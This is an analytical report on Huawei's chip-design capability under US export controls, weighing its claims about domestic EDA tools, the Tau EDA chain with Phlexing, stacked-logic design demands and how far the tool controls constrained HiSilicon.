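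In October 2024 TechInsights took an Ascend 910B apart and found a die made by TSMC. TSMC alerted the US government and stopped shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer for which it had made a matching die. Sophgo denied having any business with Huawei. BIS added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025. US officials later told the think tank CSIS that TSMC had produced more than two million dies for the 910B. In October 2025 TechInsights also found TSMC dies in samples of the 910C, which combines two such dies in one package.

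Sales of these chips are poor evidence of what SMIC could manufacture, because TSMC dies are documented in both the 910B and the 910C. SMIC reportedly made dies for both too, but if the officials' figure is right, TSMC's dies would have been enough for about a million 910Cs.

The dies are limited evidence of HiSilicon's design ability. A competent team must have prepared a layout that satisfied TSMC's rules and checks, perhaps by adapting the 910 of 2019. But a company that could order from TSMC could also lawfully buy current American design tools, as long as it did not pass them to Huawei. The dies don't show whose software produced the layout, or whether HiSilicon's engineers did all of the work.

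Huawei's roadmap scheduled the Ascend 950 for 2026, the 960 for 2027 and the 970 for 2028, according to The Next Web. Huawei does not name the manufacturer of its chips, but AsiaOne reports that SMIC is widely believed to make the Ascend line. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said in September 2026 that supply of the 950 could not meet domestic demand because of limited capacity. A shortage of manufacturing capacity does not suggest that the company had trouble designing the chips.

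He expects LogicFolding to reach the Ascend chips around 2030, in the Ascend 990. Until then the line will use more established ways of combining several dies in one package.

### The claim of 381 chips

According to He, Huawei's semiconductor business designed 381 chips for phones, AI, cars, industry and infrastructure and brought them to volume production between May 2020 and May 2026. That is about 64 a year. HiSilicon's 2020 conference profile mentioned 200 chip models in all, though the two totals may have been counted differently.

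Huawei has not published a list of the 381 chips, so it is unclear whether a Kirin 9030 and a Kirin 9030 Pro count once or twice, or whether a revised version of an old chip counts as new. The period also starts early enough to include chips that HiSilicon designed before the 2020 rule and TSMC made during the grace period, probably among them the Kirin 9000.

The count also gives a phone processor with billions of transistors the same weight as a simple controller on a 130nm process, which students in Denmark have designed with free software. Without a breakdown by process and size, the 381 chips could be a few dozen difficult designs and hundreds of easy ones. The count also doesn't show which design software HiSilicon used. It could have designed all of the chips with American programs from 2019, or most of the simple ones with Chinese programs and only the flagships with American ones.

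Huawei (2026) says in its press release that it designed the 381 chips "based on the τ Scaling Law", its principle of reducing signal delay instead of transistor size. It presented that law only in May 2026, at the end of the six years in which it designed them. A table by He lists every Kirin before 2026 as planar, so the label can't mean that the earlier chips were stacked. The label seems to cover almost any effort to make a chip faster.

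Still, the claim is hard to dismiss entirely. Teardowns have confirmed several of the period's most demanding chips, and Huawei needed many smaller ones for the new phones, network equipment and AI systems it kept releasing. Even if the true number of new designs were half what was claimed, HiSilicon would have completed more than 30 per year after losing updates to its tools.

### The claim of no US-made components

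In September 2026 Huawei said that the Kirin 9050 Pro contained no US-made components (Amir, 2026, *Huawei says its new smartphone chip is entirely free of any US-made*). Amir adds that the company had already declared its phones free of American parts in 2019.

Layout programs and etching machines are not components of a chip in the ordinary sense, because a component is a physical part. Huawei could therefore truthfully say that a processor had no US-made components even if it had designed the processor with Synopsys software and SMIC had manufactured it on American equipment. The components also need not all be Chinese. The Kirin 9030 Pro package that Ahmad and Wagner opened contained memory from Samsung of South Korea.

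The direct product rule doesn't depend on components either, so a chip with no American parts can still require a licence. On the software, He writes that Huawei has preliminary internal tools for LogicFolding that give useful results, and thanks design-tool partners without naming them. Neither remark rules out the use of American programs for the rest of the work.

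## What did Huawei claim in 2023 about tools for 14nm and above?

In February 2023 Huawei claimed that it and several Chinese companies had largely replaced foreign EDA tools for chips at 14nm and older, larger nodes. It planned to finish verifying the replacements that year, but is not known to have said that it did. Huawei has not published the details outsiders would need to judge the claim. The claim didn't cover the 7nm-class process used for the Kirin 9000S, a chip that went on sale six months later.

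### The speech

Eric Xu (Xu Zhijun), one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, made the claim on 28 February at an internal meeting for the teams that build the company's development tools. Chinese financial media reported it on 24 March. A transcript also circulated on social media, and a Huawei representative confirmed it, according to Bloomberg's *Huawei Touts Progress Replacing Chip Design Software Led by US*. *Huawei achieves breakthrough in EDA tools for chips* (Ma, 2023) reports that Huawei also confirmed the remarks to China Daily. There is little doubt that Xu made the claim, but he made it in a speech to motivate staff, without the technical documents that accompany a product launch.

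The translations differ in one important word, "basically". Bloomberg reported that Huawei had "basically realized the goal of building indigenous tools", and the Reuters text in Aaj English TV's *Huawei makes breakthroughs in design tools for 14nm chips* also includes the word. China Daily left it out and wrote that Huawei had completed the work. "Basically" suggests that some gaps remained. According to Pandaily's *Huawei Completes Localization of EDA Tools above 14nm*, Xu also said of Huawei's development tools in general that many still needed refinement, and that Huawei had to attract more talent from around the world.

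### What "14nm and above" means

Node numbers get smaller as the technology advances, so "14nm and above" means 14nm and older nodes such as 28nm and 40nm. It excludes 10nm, 7nm and 5nm.

Some English reports reversed this. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Develops Design Tools for 14nm Chips Amid US Ban* said that Huawei would finish testing software for "14nm and more advanced chips", although the same article quotes the phrase "above 14nm" from the speech. DIGITIMES used almost the same sentence in an October 2023 article on how HiSilicon designed the Kirin 9000S. The mistake matters in that article because tools for 14nm and more advanced chips would cover the Kirin 9000S, a 7nm processor, and so would seem to explain how HiSilicon designed it.

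It is slightly unclear whether the claim includes 14nm itself. A commenter on a chip industry forum, where Nenni posted *Huawei reportedly says it has developed domestic chip design tools*, pointed out that the original text has no word for "inclusive". Bloomberg's translation, "as advanced as 14-nanometer", includes 14nm and is the more natural reading. The claim would be much weaker if Xu had meant only larger nodes, because 14nm chips use FinFETs, whereas 28nm chips use older, flat transistors that are easier to design for.

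Phones first used 14nm chips in the mid-2010s, and HiSilicon had finished a 16nm chip with Synopsys tools by early 2015, so Xu was describing a level that American vendors had reached about eight years earlier. Asia Times still expected such tools to cover most of the chips that China needs for industry, cars and consumer goods. HiSilicon itself had a large business in chips for surveillance cameras and televisions, which rarely need the newest process. The Register, quoted in Slashdot's *Huawei Claims To Have Built Its Own 14nm Chip Design Suite* (2023), connected the choice of 14nm with what SMIC could make at scale.

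### The 78 tools

Xu also said that Huawei had replaced 78 tools in three years. The Register understood these replacements, including the 14nm platform, to be substitutes for American and European chip design toolkits. Chip design has more than 40 steps, so 78 tools might seem enough to cover them all.

The 78 tools cover much more than chip design. Gao's *Chinese tech conglomerate Huawei makes breakthroughs in EDA tools for 14nm chips* describes them as tools for hardware, software and chip development together. TechNode's *Huawei claims 14nm chip design suite breakthrough* (2023) calls them "software and hardware development tools". Pandaily's translation of the speech uses similar words, so Xu may have counted the chip tools separately. None of the reports gives the number of EDA programs.

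Pandaily gave examples of the other tools Huawei was replacing. Since 2018, the company had been building tools for writing, compiling, testing and releasing code. For hardware, it had programs for drawing circuit diagrams, laying out circuit boards, designing mechanical parts and simulating equipment. Board design is different from chip design, although the industry often calls both EDA. Huawei urgently needed board tools because it had redesigned more than 4,000 circuit boards in three years to use replacement components, according to its founder, Ren Zhengfei.

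The user numbers in the speech also cover this wider collection. Xu said about 200,000 software developers and 197,000 hardware developers used the tools every month, and that 203 companies were willing to pay for the software tools. HiSilicon reported just over 7,000 employees in 2020, so nearly all of the 197,000 hardware developers must have been doing something other than designing its chips.

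### What Xu left out

The published accounts of the speech leave these points open:

- whether the tools formed a full flow;
- which foundry's 14nm process they supported;
- whether Huawei had taped out a chip with them, and which one;
- how their speed and results compared with those of American tools;
- which companies had helped to develop them.

Gao relays the Chinese magazine Caijing's description of "a complete set of software design tools", but the phrase doesn't establish that Huawei's tools covered every step of chip design. Caijing was praising Huawei for working on hardware, software and chip tools at the same time.

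The state of the rest of China's EDA industry gives some reason to doubt Huawei's claim. Fuller (2021), in *China's Counter-Strategy to American Export Controls in Integrated Circuits*, listed EDA among the areas in which China had "very weak capabilities". Laha (2024), in *PRC Pursues Chip Design Software Dominance*, cites an October 2023 brokerage report that Empyrean, the largest Chinese vendor, could not yet cover the whole digital flow on its own. Phone processors are mostly digital. ChinaTalk's *Holes in the chip design software* seems to contradict this report, since it says Empyrean had a full flow at 28nm, which Cadence had offered for thirteen years. Both can be right if Empyrean's full flow was for analog circuits, its traditional strength.

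Huawei may have filled the gaps with its own programs and those of smaller vendors. If so, "localised" might mean that at least one Chinese program existed for each step. Engineers would still have to make the programs work together.

The missing foundry is just as important. Pranay Kotasthane of the Takshashila Institution, an Indian research centre, told CNBC that designs fail in silicon unless the design firm and the foundry have worked through the process design kit together. Kotasthane saw "not enough proof yet" that Chinese EDA companies had overcome this barrier. Asia Times, citing DIGITIMES, did count eight Chinese companies among the 23 EDA firms working with Samsung's foundry. But a vendor can qualify one specialised program with a foundry without offering the other tools needed to design a chip, and Samsung could not make chips for Huawei without a US licence.

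Richardson and Aarne report that SMIC, the obvious partner for Huawei, stopped 14nm production within a year of the October 2022 controls. Huawei planned to verify its tools in 2023, so if the report is right, it may have had trouble getting test chips made at 14nm.

### Partners and investments

Caixin's *Huawei Develops Chip Design Tool to Counter U.S. Curbs on Tech Exports* (2023) mentions "several domestic software companies" as co-developers, and the other reports are no more specific. Empyrean's shares rose by as much as 7% on the Monday after the news, but according to Bloomberg, the company had said only that it had solid commercial ties with major Chinese chip designers and manufacturers, not that it had helped write Huawei's tools.

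Huawei's investments are better documented. It set up an investment company, Hubble, in April 2019, a month before Huawei was added to the Entity List. Hubble first invested in makers of materials and optical chips, then turned to EDA in late 2020 and early 2021, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei investment subsidiary buys 40 companies in 3 years* (2021). Despite the word "buys" in that title, most of these deals were for minority stakes. KrASIA's *Huawei ramps up chip investment in fight for survival* puts Hubble's stakes at between 3% and 15%, with the highest in NineCube, an EDA company in Wuhan, in December 2020.

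By July 2021 Hubble had invested in at least four EDA companies. SMM's *Another drop in the field of EDA* (2021) lists NineCube, Wuxi Feipu and Lixin Software as earlier investments and reports a new one in Akas Microelectronics of Shanghai. A chip design expert who had returned from Silicon Valley founded Akas in May 2020, with core staff from companies such as Cadence and Synopsys. Hubble was one of four new shareholders when Akas raised its registered capital from 12 million to 16 million yuan. If those four contributed all the new capital, they held a quarter of the company between them.

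The timing fits, since Huawei invested roughly two years before the speech. The investments also show that Huawei wanted more than its own programmers could produce, even though Bloomberg reports that it was trying to hire scores of experienced engineers for the work. But a minority stake doesn't prove that a company contributed to the 14nm tools, and Huawei could work with vendors in which it owned nothing. Later public contacts are no more conclusive. Peking University lists HiSilicon's chief information officer and executives of domestic vendors among the guests at a May 2024 symposium organised by EDA², a Chinese cooperation body for design software.

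### Did Huawei finish the verification?

Xu promised "comprehensive" verification in 2023 without defining the term. The easiest method would be to run some of HiSilicon's many old designs through the new tools and compare the results with those from American software. A more demanding test is to manufacture a chip and measure whether its speed and power match the tools' predictions. That takes months, so Huawei would have needed to send a design for manufacturing by about the autumn to have results within the year. According to KrASIA, Huawei had been building a small research production line in Shenzhen since late 2020 to help its designs move smoothly into production. The line may have been useful for such tests, but its process node is not public.

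The first users of a new tool bear much of the risk of undiscovered errors. People familiar with the matter told China Daily that Chinese insurers had created policies to encourage companies to use domestic chip products, including EDA tools.

In October 2023, DIGITIMES still reported that Huawei expected to finish the tests that year. In March 2024, Laha discussed the 14nm claim with the caveat "if such reports are credible". The only later report of success is from TrendForce, which cites EE Times China as saying that Huawei had confirmed full validation by 2023. TrendForce doesn't quote a Huawei statement or name a tool or chip. EE Times China may have had information from the company, but it could just as easily have reported the plan for 2023 as if it had been completed.

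Huawei may well have finished the work without announcing it, as companies seldom publicise internal tests. Xu said that partners and customers would be able to use the software, and Gao reports a plan to offer some of the tools through Huawei's cloud service. A chip from an outside customer would be much better evidence than another speech, if the customer disclosed which steps it had done with Huawei's tools.

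### The claim beside the Kirin 9000S

Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro on 29 August 2023, six months after Xu's speech, so HiSilicon must have completed the phone's 7nm-class processor by about the time he spoke. If the tools worked only at 14nm and above, as Xu described, they cannot account for the whole chip.

The work needed to extend design tools from 14nm to 7nm depends on the design step. A simulator that checks the circuit description works the same way for any node, so HiSilicon could have used a domestic one for the Kirin 9000S regardless of what the other tools could do. Much of a synthesis program can also be reused once it has the new cells. Routing, extraction and the layout checks change the most. Tools that fully support 14nm must already handle FinFETs and wires split between two masks. At 7nm, more layers need several masks, especially at SMIC, which lacks the extreme ultraviolet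 machines that can print some of them in one exposure. The wires are also thinner and more resistive, so extraction errors matter more.

So a working set of 14nm tools would have been a good basis for 7nm tools, and much better than a 28nm set. Huawei could have been developing the extensions to 7nm in early 2023 without mentioning them. It did not announce the Kirin 9000S in advance either, so its silence about 7nm tools is weak evidence that it had none. But Xu was addressing the people who built the tools. If they had just used them to design a 7nm flagship, celebrating 14nm would have been odd, unless Xu expected the speech to leak.

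The 14nm figure also doesn't show the limits of HiSilicon's engineers, who had designed 7nm chips with American software before the ban. Later reports sometimes conflate the two nodes. In *Huawei Has Reportedly Developed 14nm EDA Tools*, Sohail relays a claim that Huawei would use the 14nm tools for the Kirin 9020, which SMIC makes on its 7nm-class process. Huawei could have used them for some design steps, or may have extended them by then, but Sohail mentions neither possibility and gives no evidence that the tools had been used for the chip.

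## How far have the domestic tools come since 2023?

In November 2026 Huawei and Phlexing, a design-software vendor in Hangzhou, presented a chain of Chinese EDA tools and said they had tested it on a real chip project. That is more specific than the 14nm claim of 2023, which named no EDA program or partner. But the published accounts don't identify the chip, its process node or the steps for which Huawei still uses foreign software. The two tools they name both analyse layouts produced by other programs. There is much less evidence that Chinese programs can produce the layout of a flagship chip, and stacking has made that job harder.

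### The tool chain of November 2026

He Qing, Phlexing's chairman, described the tool chain on 24 November at Huawei's forum on innovation and intellectual property in Beijing. Its name, 韬EDA or Tau EDA, refers to Huawei's τ Scaling Law, or Tau law. He Qing called it the industry's first successful integration of a domestic EDA tool chain, according to TechNode's *Huawei connects Chinese chip-design tools in real-world project* (2026).

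One of the two tools, GloryEX, extracts the resistance and capacitance of a chip's wires. A small error at this step can let a faulty design pass. For example, the multiplier path from the first section has a clock period of 500 picoseconds. If its wires really need 135 picoseconds, the signal arrives 5 picoseconds late. But if the extraction tool underestimates this wire delay by 10%, the timing program uses 121.5 picoseconds and reports that the signal arrives 8.5 picoseconds early.

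The other tool, GloryBolt, checks whether the power network can supply a steady voltage to every part of the chip. This matters more in Huawei's stacked chips because they run at lower voltages. *Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?* (He, 2026) reports that the AI unit of the newest Kirin does its predecessor's work at 0.55 volts instead of 0.85. A dip of 50 millivolts would be about 6% of the old unit's supply voltage and about 9% of the new one's.

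TechNode reports that Huawei then connected Phlexing's programs with other Chinese tools and coordinated chip designers, foundries and packaging companies around one workflow. In such a workflow, the extraction program writes a file with the resistance and capacitance of every wire, and the timing program has to match each entry with the right wire in a netlist from a third program. If the vendors follow different conventions, someone has to write converters and check that no data is lost. Synopsys and Cadence do most of this work for customers who buy a full flow from them.

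Chinese customers have had no such single supplier, although Reinsch and Junusova cite conference data that put 87 of the world's 140 EDA participants in China. In May 2026, the Chinese electronics newspaper 中国电子报 (2026) quoted the industry figure Zhang Kefei, who still described a common interface standard as something the industry might establish in future. Huawei could plausibly get the separate tools to work together, since it is a large user of its own tools and can make it worthwhile for vendors to cooperate.

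Huawei and Phlexing also began to develop a combined process design kit in 2024, according to 凤凰网科技. They want a single kit to suit different processes, length scales and chip structures, which would help with a stack whose two dies come from different production lines. Their joint projects added 27 product functions in 2025 and 37 in 2026, and the companies plan another 30 for 2027.

That makes 94 functions in three years, but a function could be anything from a new model of capacitance to an extra report format. As with the 78 tools of 2023, the number is hard to interpret without a list. The plan for 2027 does suggest that the programs still lack things Huawei wants.

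### What the test on a real chip leaves open

凤凰网科技 calls the test 串联验证, roughly "verification of tools connected in series", which fits a trial of whether data pass correctly from one program to the next. Huawei's engineers could have run such a trial on a finished design and compared the results with those from the American tools they had used the first time. They could also have used the chain to sign off a new chip and then had it manufactured, which would be far stronger evidence. Neither published account mentions a tape-out or measurements on finished silicon.

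Huawei also didn't name the process node, which matters just as much. A chain that works at 28nm would be useful for many of HiSilicon's camera and network chips, but it would not help with a Kirin. Huawei has become less specific on this point since 2023, when Xu named 14nm. A domestic chain also doesn't have to cover every step, because engineers could synthesise a circuit with an old copy of Design Compiler, pass the netlist to Chinese programs and still describe the linked part as a domestic tool chain.

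If the chain is the first of its kind, HiSilicon designed the Kirin 9000S, 9010, 9020 and 9030 without an integrated set of Chinese tools. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that Huawei had replaced American software by 2023. But the chairman of a company that sells the tools has every reason to say "first", and may have meant only commercial products, not Huawei's internal software. The statement is therefore modest evidence that no Kirin was designed entirely with Chinese tools before 2026. It doesn't establish whether the Kirin 9050 Pro was the chip in the test.

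### The design flow, step by step

Chinese companies now offer tools for most of the design steps, though few say publicly how their products perform on an advanced chip. The ratings in the last column are rough judgements that apply to designing a flagship phone processor.

| Step | Chinese tool | Node the maker claims | Main evidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation and debugging | UniVista's UVS+ and UVD+ | Hardly matters here | Product launch | Moderate |
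| Emulation | UniVista's UVHS-2 | Hardly matters here | Product launch | Moderate |
| Logic synthesis | None named in Huawei's chain | None | Research on add-ons | Wide |
| Placement and routing | X-Times' implementation tools | Unclear | Vendor's talk | Widest |
| Extraction | Phlexing's GloryEX | None disclosed for the Huawei project | Trial reported by the vendor | Narrowing |
| Timing sign-off | None named in Huawei's chain | None | None | Wide |
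| Power sign-off | Phlexing's GloryBolt | None disclosed for the Huawei project | Trial reported by the vendor | Narrowing |
| Layout checks | Empyrean's Argus | Unclear | Product launch | Moderate |

No outside organisation is known to have confirmed that any of these tools works for designing a 7nm-class Kirin. The closest to outside confirmation is some Chinese vendors' work with Samsung's foundry. HiSilicon could answer much of the question by publishing a comparison of the domestic tools with its American ones. But that would reveal which American programs it still runs, and its licences may forbid such comparisons.

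Simulation is the easiest step to replace because it doesn't depend on the node. In 2025 the Chinese vendor UniVista launched a simulator, a debugger and a hardware system for testing very large designs. 环球网's *EDA国产进阶,合见工软以重大技术革新重塑行业格局* calls UniVista the only Chinese company that covers all of digital verification as well as the design of test circuits, the extra logic a factory uses to find defective chips. The article reads like company publicity, and it describes the performance only as comparable with international benchmarks in several respects. For HiSilicon, speed is probably the main issue. A simulator that takes twice as long finds the same errors, but engineers can run only half as many tests before the tape-out date.

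The best public evidence from inside HiSilicon on logic synthesis is *BottleneckNet* (何, 邸 and colleagues, 2025), which describes an addition to the tools, not a replacement for them. Three of the paper's six authors work at HiSilicon. It addresses a problem with estimating wire delays before layout. The paths that look slowest are often not the slowest after layout, so engineers spend time on the wrong ones.

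They use a graph neural network, a machine-learning model that takes a network of connected items as its input, in this case the cells of the netlist. A large chip has too many cells to train on at once, so they break the netlist into subgraphs around its registers, and the model predicts which paths will limit the clock after layout. A good prediction would save some rounds of placement and routing, which is most useful to a company whose layout tools no longer get faster through updates. But the method starts from a netlist that a synthesis program has already produced, and that program could in principle be an American one from 2019 or a Chinese one. The work therefore shows that HiSilicon is improving its design methods, but not whose synthesis tool it uses.

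The gap is probably widest in placement and routing. X-Times Design Automation works on digital implementation, the industry's term for turning a netlist into a layout. In *The Evolution from Digital Implementation EDA to ADA*, Ding presented the company at a workshop for AI hardware founders. Ding argues that conventional programs struggle with efficiency, accuracy and scale, and proposes a shift to AI-driven automation. The presentation offers a research direction and a sales argument but doesn't document any finished chips.

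Layout is also likely to lag because its tools are harder to replace gradually than analysis tools. A company can run an old and a new analysis program on the same layout and investigate every difference. HiSilicon can do this with its old American tools as long as their licence keys last, and it can measure finished chips as a further check. Two layout programs, however, produce different layouts, and one is usually worse. If a Chinese program needed 10% more area for the Kirin 9030, the die would grow from about 140 to 154 square millimetres, and SMIC would get about 9% fewer chips from each wafer. Huawei says its supply of advanced chips is already too small, so it has good reason to keep using its best layout tool for its flagships and try the domestic one on cheaper products first.

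The final timing check falls between these cases. It is done with an analysis tool, so HiSilicon can compare old and new versions, but the tool needs accurate models of every cell and a foundry that accepts its results. GloryEX supplies only the wire data for this check. Huawei and Phlexing have not said which program does the rest.

Empyrean has a product, Argus, for the layout checks. Cao (2026), in *Can Huawei’s breakthrough help China’s chip design software firms catch US rivals?*, reports that in June 2026 Empyrean presented Argus as a verification platform for three-dimensional chips and called such chips "a key carrier" for Huawei's Tau law. The analysts Cao cites expect Chinese vendors to find it very hard to break the dominance of their US rivals.

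Empyrean also expects AI agents to help. Its solutions director, Yang Zusheng, told 中国电子报 that one program could direct several specialised agents for design, verification, layout and debugging, because no single agent masters all of these fields. The newspaper reported that leading Chinese and foreign vendors had released such products but were still testing whether the approach was feasible. An agent that can operate several vendors' programs could eventually help with the linking problem by doing some of the work engineers now do by hand, but it would not improve a weak router.

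A lack of money may limit the progress of domestic tools. *国产 EDA 并购潮涌，AI+先进制程驱动“芯片之母”崛起* (吴 and 胡, 2025), a report from the brokerage China Galaxy Securities, forecasts a Chinese EDA market of 22.2 billion yuan (roughly $3 billion) in 2026, with growth of 20%. The three large American vendors have taken most of that market, and dozens of Chinese companies share the rest. Huawei can fund tools that the market alone would not, but a vendor with few other customers finds fewer of the bugs in its software.

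### What stacked logic asks of the tools

Most of the tools in the table were developed for flat chips. Huawei's LogicFolding splits a processor's circuits between bonded layers, so designers must also decide which layer each part should go on.

Twenty whole blocks can be arranged on two layers in about a million ways, and a computer can try them all. He's May paper calls for tools that divide the logic cell by cell and treat the whole stack as one continuous design. Even the small 342-cell multiplier from the first section has about 10¹⁰³ possible divisions. No computer can try them all, so the tool needs a method that finds a good division without checking most of the bad ones.

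The bond at each crossing between the layers also adds some resistance and capacitance, and connections that pass through the silicon take up space that cells could use. He therefore says that folding is worthwhile only if the benefit from shorter wires and saved area exceeds the delay that the vertical connections add. Suppose that folding saves 30% of a path's wire delay and that each crossing adds 2 picoseconds, an invented figure. A path with 110 picoseconds of wire delay that crosses to the other layer and back saves 33 picoseconds and loses 4. A path with only 10 picoseconds of wire delay saves 3 and loses 4, so the tool should leave it on one layer. The tool has to make this choice before the exact wire routes are known.

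Synthesis is more complicated if the layers come from different processes, as analysts believe they do in the Kirin 9050 Pro. The synthesis program normally chooses cells from one library, but a cell from SMIC's N+3 process can't go on an N+2 layer. *Toward Sustainable and Transparent Benchmarking for Academic Physical Design Research* (2026) describes one workaround in a research flow. Engineers synthesise the circuit using only cells that exist in both processes, then assign the cells to layers and replace each with the version for its layer. This keeps the flow simple but rules out any cell that only one process offers. Engineers must also hide connection points that the two versions don't share from the synthesis program, and check that the circuit still works as intended.

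Timing analysis becomes harder with two bonded wafers because they may come from different production lots, and one can be fast while the other is slow. Neighbouring gates on one wafer went through the same machines together, so they tend to be similarly fast or slow. A tool that tests slow, typical and fast conditions has three cases for one layer and nine for two. He writes that the variation between wafers most affects the clock network and hold time, the short period after the clock tick when a register's input must stay unchanged. If new data arrive too early, the register may store the wrong value, and running the clock more slowly doesn't help.

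Huawei reduced this burden by adjusting the clock's timing after manufacture, which, according to He, improved performance by more than 5%. This adjustment can make up for some of what the design tools failed to predict.

Heat connects all of these problems. On 29 May, 中国电子报 described the old way of working, in which one team draws the layout and passes it on, and the last team calculates the heat. If the chip would overheat, the project may have to start again. In a stack, the placement program needs a temperature estimate while it is still moving cells around. A hot circuit leaks more current, which heats it further, and its delays also change, so the timing and heat results depend on each other.

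Huawei's own measurements show that folding made the heat problem worse in one case. The signal processor in the new Kirin used 25% less power than the flat version, but its footprint shrank by 40%, so its power per square millimetre rose by 24%, according to He's September paper. Huawei says it corrected this in a second version, for its 2027 chip. The AI unit, graphics processor and main core used less power per square millimetre than the old chip at the same performance, but more at full speed. He therefore wants design tools that alternate hot and cool logic between the layers so that two hotspots never lie on top of each other.

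GloryEX and GloryBolt address part of this list. In a stack bonded face to face, the top wires of one die lie very close to those of the other, so an extraction tool that analyzes each die separately will miss some of the capacitance between them. Power for the upper die of the Kirin 9050 Pro passes through the lower one, which a check of either die's supply network alone would miss. 凤凰网科技 reports that Phlexing's work with Huawei covers stacking and hybrid bonding. Neither GloryEX nor GloryBolt assigns cells to layers.

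### From two flat layouts to one stacked design

Engineers can avoid much of this difficulty by treating the dies as separate designs. 钛媒体's *韬（τ）定律对EDA提出哪些新要求?*, citing Peking University, calls this usual approach pseudo-3D. After synthesis, engineers permanently assign each block to one die, then lay out each die with ordinary software for flat chips. In a true-3D flow, the tool can move individual cells between dies throughout the design process and restructure logic across the boundary.

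The pseudo-3D approach matters for HiSilicon because it works with old software. Researchers have adapted commercial flat-chip tools to stacked designs for at least a decade. *Cascade2D*, a 2016 method cited in *CU-3D* (2026), did so for chips with several layers of transistors. HiSilicon could have used frozen versions of its American layout programs in the same way, adding its own scripts to divide the design and align the connections between the dies.

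This probably explains much of the design of the Kirin 9050 Pro, whose lower die is mostly cache and input/output. Engineers can assign such blocks to a layer by hand, and the preliminary internal tools that He mentions might have been enough for the few paths that Huawei folded. The chip shows that HiSilicon can design and check very finely spaced connections between two dies, but it isn't evidence that Huawei or anyone else in China has a mature true-3D layout tool.

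Researchers at Peking University have built a prototype 3D chip design tool. They presented it a day after Huawei announced the Tau law in May 2026, so they must have begun well before the announcement, perhaps with Huawei's knowledge. TrendForce's *Peking Univ. Unveils EDA for Huawei LogicFolding* (2026) says they tailored the tool to Huawei's design method. In early tests on open-source circuits, it reduced total wire length by 30%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese university builds 3D chip design tool tailored to Huawei's ‘LogicFolding’ architecture*.

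The significance of a 30% saving in wire length depends on the layout it is measured against. Splitting a square circuit evenly over two layers halves its area and makes each side about 29% shorter (1/√2 is 0.71). The wires would shrink by roughly the same proportion even without any clever optimization. A 30% saving over a flat layout would therefore show that the prototype works, but the same saving over a good pseudo-3D layout would be a major advance. Open-source test circuits are also far smaller and simpler than a Kirin, and the prototype would still need SMIC's confidential data to lay out a Kirin.

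*CU-3D*, with funding from Hong Kong's Research Grants Council, presents a flow that takes a stacked chip from circuit description to layout. The Chinese vendor Xpeedic added a design kit for three-dimensional chips to the software version it released on 30 October 2026, as reported in 界面's *芯和半导体发布EDA2027版本，AI for EDA走向平台化* (2026). With this kit, Argus and Phlexing's tools, Chinese designers have several programs that can describe, simulate or check a stack. For dividing and placing the stack's logic, there are still only university prototypes and Huawei's undisclosed internal work.

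### The view of Huawei's own EDA chief

Huang Yu, chief scientist for EDA in Huawei's semiconductor business, said at a chip trade fair on 15 October 2026 that the greatest challenge for the Tau law was EDA tools. According to 东方财富网's *华为黄宇：韬定律最大挑战在于EDA工具* (2026), Huang added that manufacturing, engineering and system design were also challenges. 快科技's *华为半导体EDA首席科学家黄宇：韬定律最大挑战在于EDA工具* (2026) adds that the challenge concerns tools for the full flow, but the direct quotation does not include those words.

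The statement is more credible because it doesn't flatter Huawei, which had launched its first folded chip five weeks earlier with publicity that stressed how well the method worked. A scientist who runs EDA research has some interest in calling EDA the most important problem, and may overrate it a little. Still, the ranking matches that of He, who in May called a new tool chain the most important enabling investment of the next decade. In September He wrote that most of the work of folding the main processor core remained, and that it would take three to five years and require advanced EDA tools, among other things.

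Huang was talking about stacked chips, though, so his remark isn't an admission that Huawei lacks tools for flat ones. The tool chain with Phlexing appeared 40 days later and may be part of Huawei's answer, but two analysis programs and unnamed partners don't remove the difficulty Huang described.

Outside analysts were unsure for similar reasons. TechInsights' *Huawei’s Strategic Assault on Moore’s Law* (2026), published a week after the Tau law's announcement, listed the progress of China's EDA companies as the biggest unknown, and also asked how well their tools handled folded designs and what Huawei was doing about heat. It dismissed LogicFolding as a new name for advanced packaging and noted that cost and heat had held back similar ideas for five decades. Huawei has since shipped a working stacked processor and published heat measurements, which partly answers the question about heat.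 The progress of the domestic tools is almost as unclear as it was in June.

TechInsights also thought that China's EDA industry could become a major disruptive force. This is most likely to happen in stacked design, because American vendors, too, built their programs for flat chips and have a smaller head start there than in ordinary placement and routing. Huawei also needs stacked-design tools more urgently than competitors that can still move to denser processes. But a true-3D program has to do everything a flat one does, including routing millions of wires under SMIC's rules, and the public evidence for Chinese tools is weakest on that step.

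## How much did the design-tool controls constrain Huawei?

An export control binds if the company would have made better chips without it, or made the same chips sooner or more cheaply. HiSilicon might have designed better Kirins with current tools, so its steady output of new ones doesn't prove that the controls on design tools failed. But even a control that made every chip just 2% larger would bind, so asking how much the controls constrained Huawei is more useful than asking whether they did.

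The tool controls probably hurt Huawei much less than the loss of TSMC did, at least until Huawei began to stack its processors. The evidence is indirect. Huawei lost access to new tools and to its main foundry within 16 months of each other, and either loss could explain much of the later damage.

### Four combinations of tools and foundry

A chip designer can have both current American tools and access to an advanced foundry, only the tools, only the foundry access, or neither. HiSilicon has been in three of these four situations.

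| | With TSMC | With SMIC only |
|---|---|---|
| Current American tools | Until May 2019: Kirin 980 | Never observed for HiSilicon |
| No new American tools | May 2019 to September 2020: Kirin 9000 | Since September 2020: Kirin 9000S to 9050 Pro |

Comparing chips that HiSilicon designed for the same foundry with and without tool updates would isolate the effect of the tools. This comparison is possible for TSMC, and it shows no visible damage, since HiSilicon lost its updates in May 2019 and still produced the Kirin 9000, a 5nm chip. But the grace period covered only wafers that TSMC had started by mid-May 2020, so HiSilicon must have finished the design within a year of losing updates, and it had probably begun before. Its tools were at most a year out of date, so the Kirin 9000 is weak evidence about the effect of using tools that are four or seven years old.

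Any later effect of the controls would show in HiSilicon's chips made at SMIC, but the comparison lacks chips made there that were designed with current American tools. Some other Chinese designers come close to providing them. They can buy current American tools but have trouble getting advanced chips made abroad, and a US rule of 19 November 2026 made this harder. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that foundries now have fewer ways to accept advanced logic chips from designers that the United States has not approved. If one of these companies used SMIC, its chips would show what current tools can do there. But its engineers and products would also differ from HiSilicon's, so the comparison would still mix several effects.

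The effect of losing TSMC as a manufacturer is much easier to see than the effect of the design-tool controls. HiSilicon's next flagship Kirin chip came almost three years after that loss, and it was slower than the chips that had competed with the previous Kirin.

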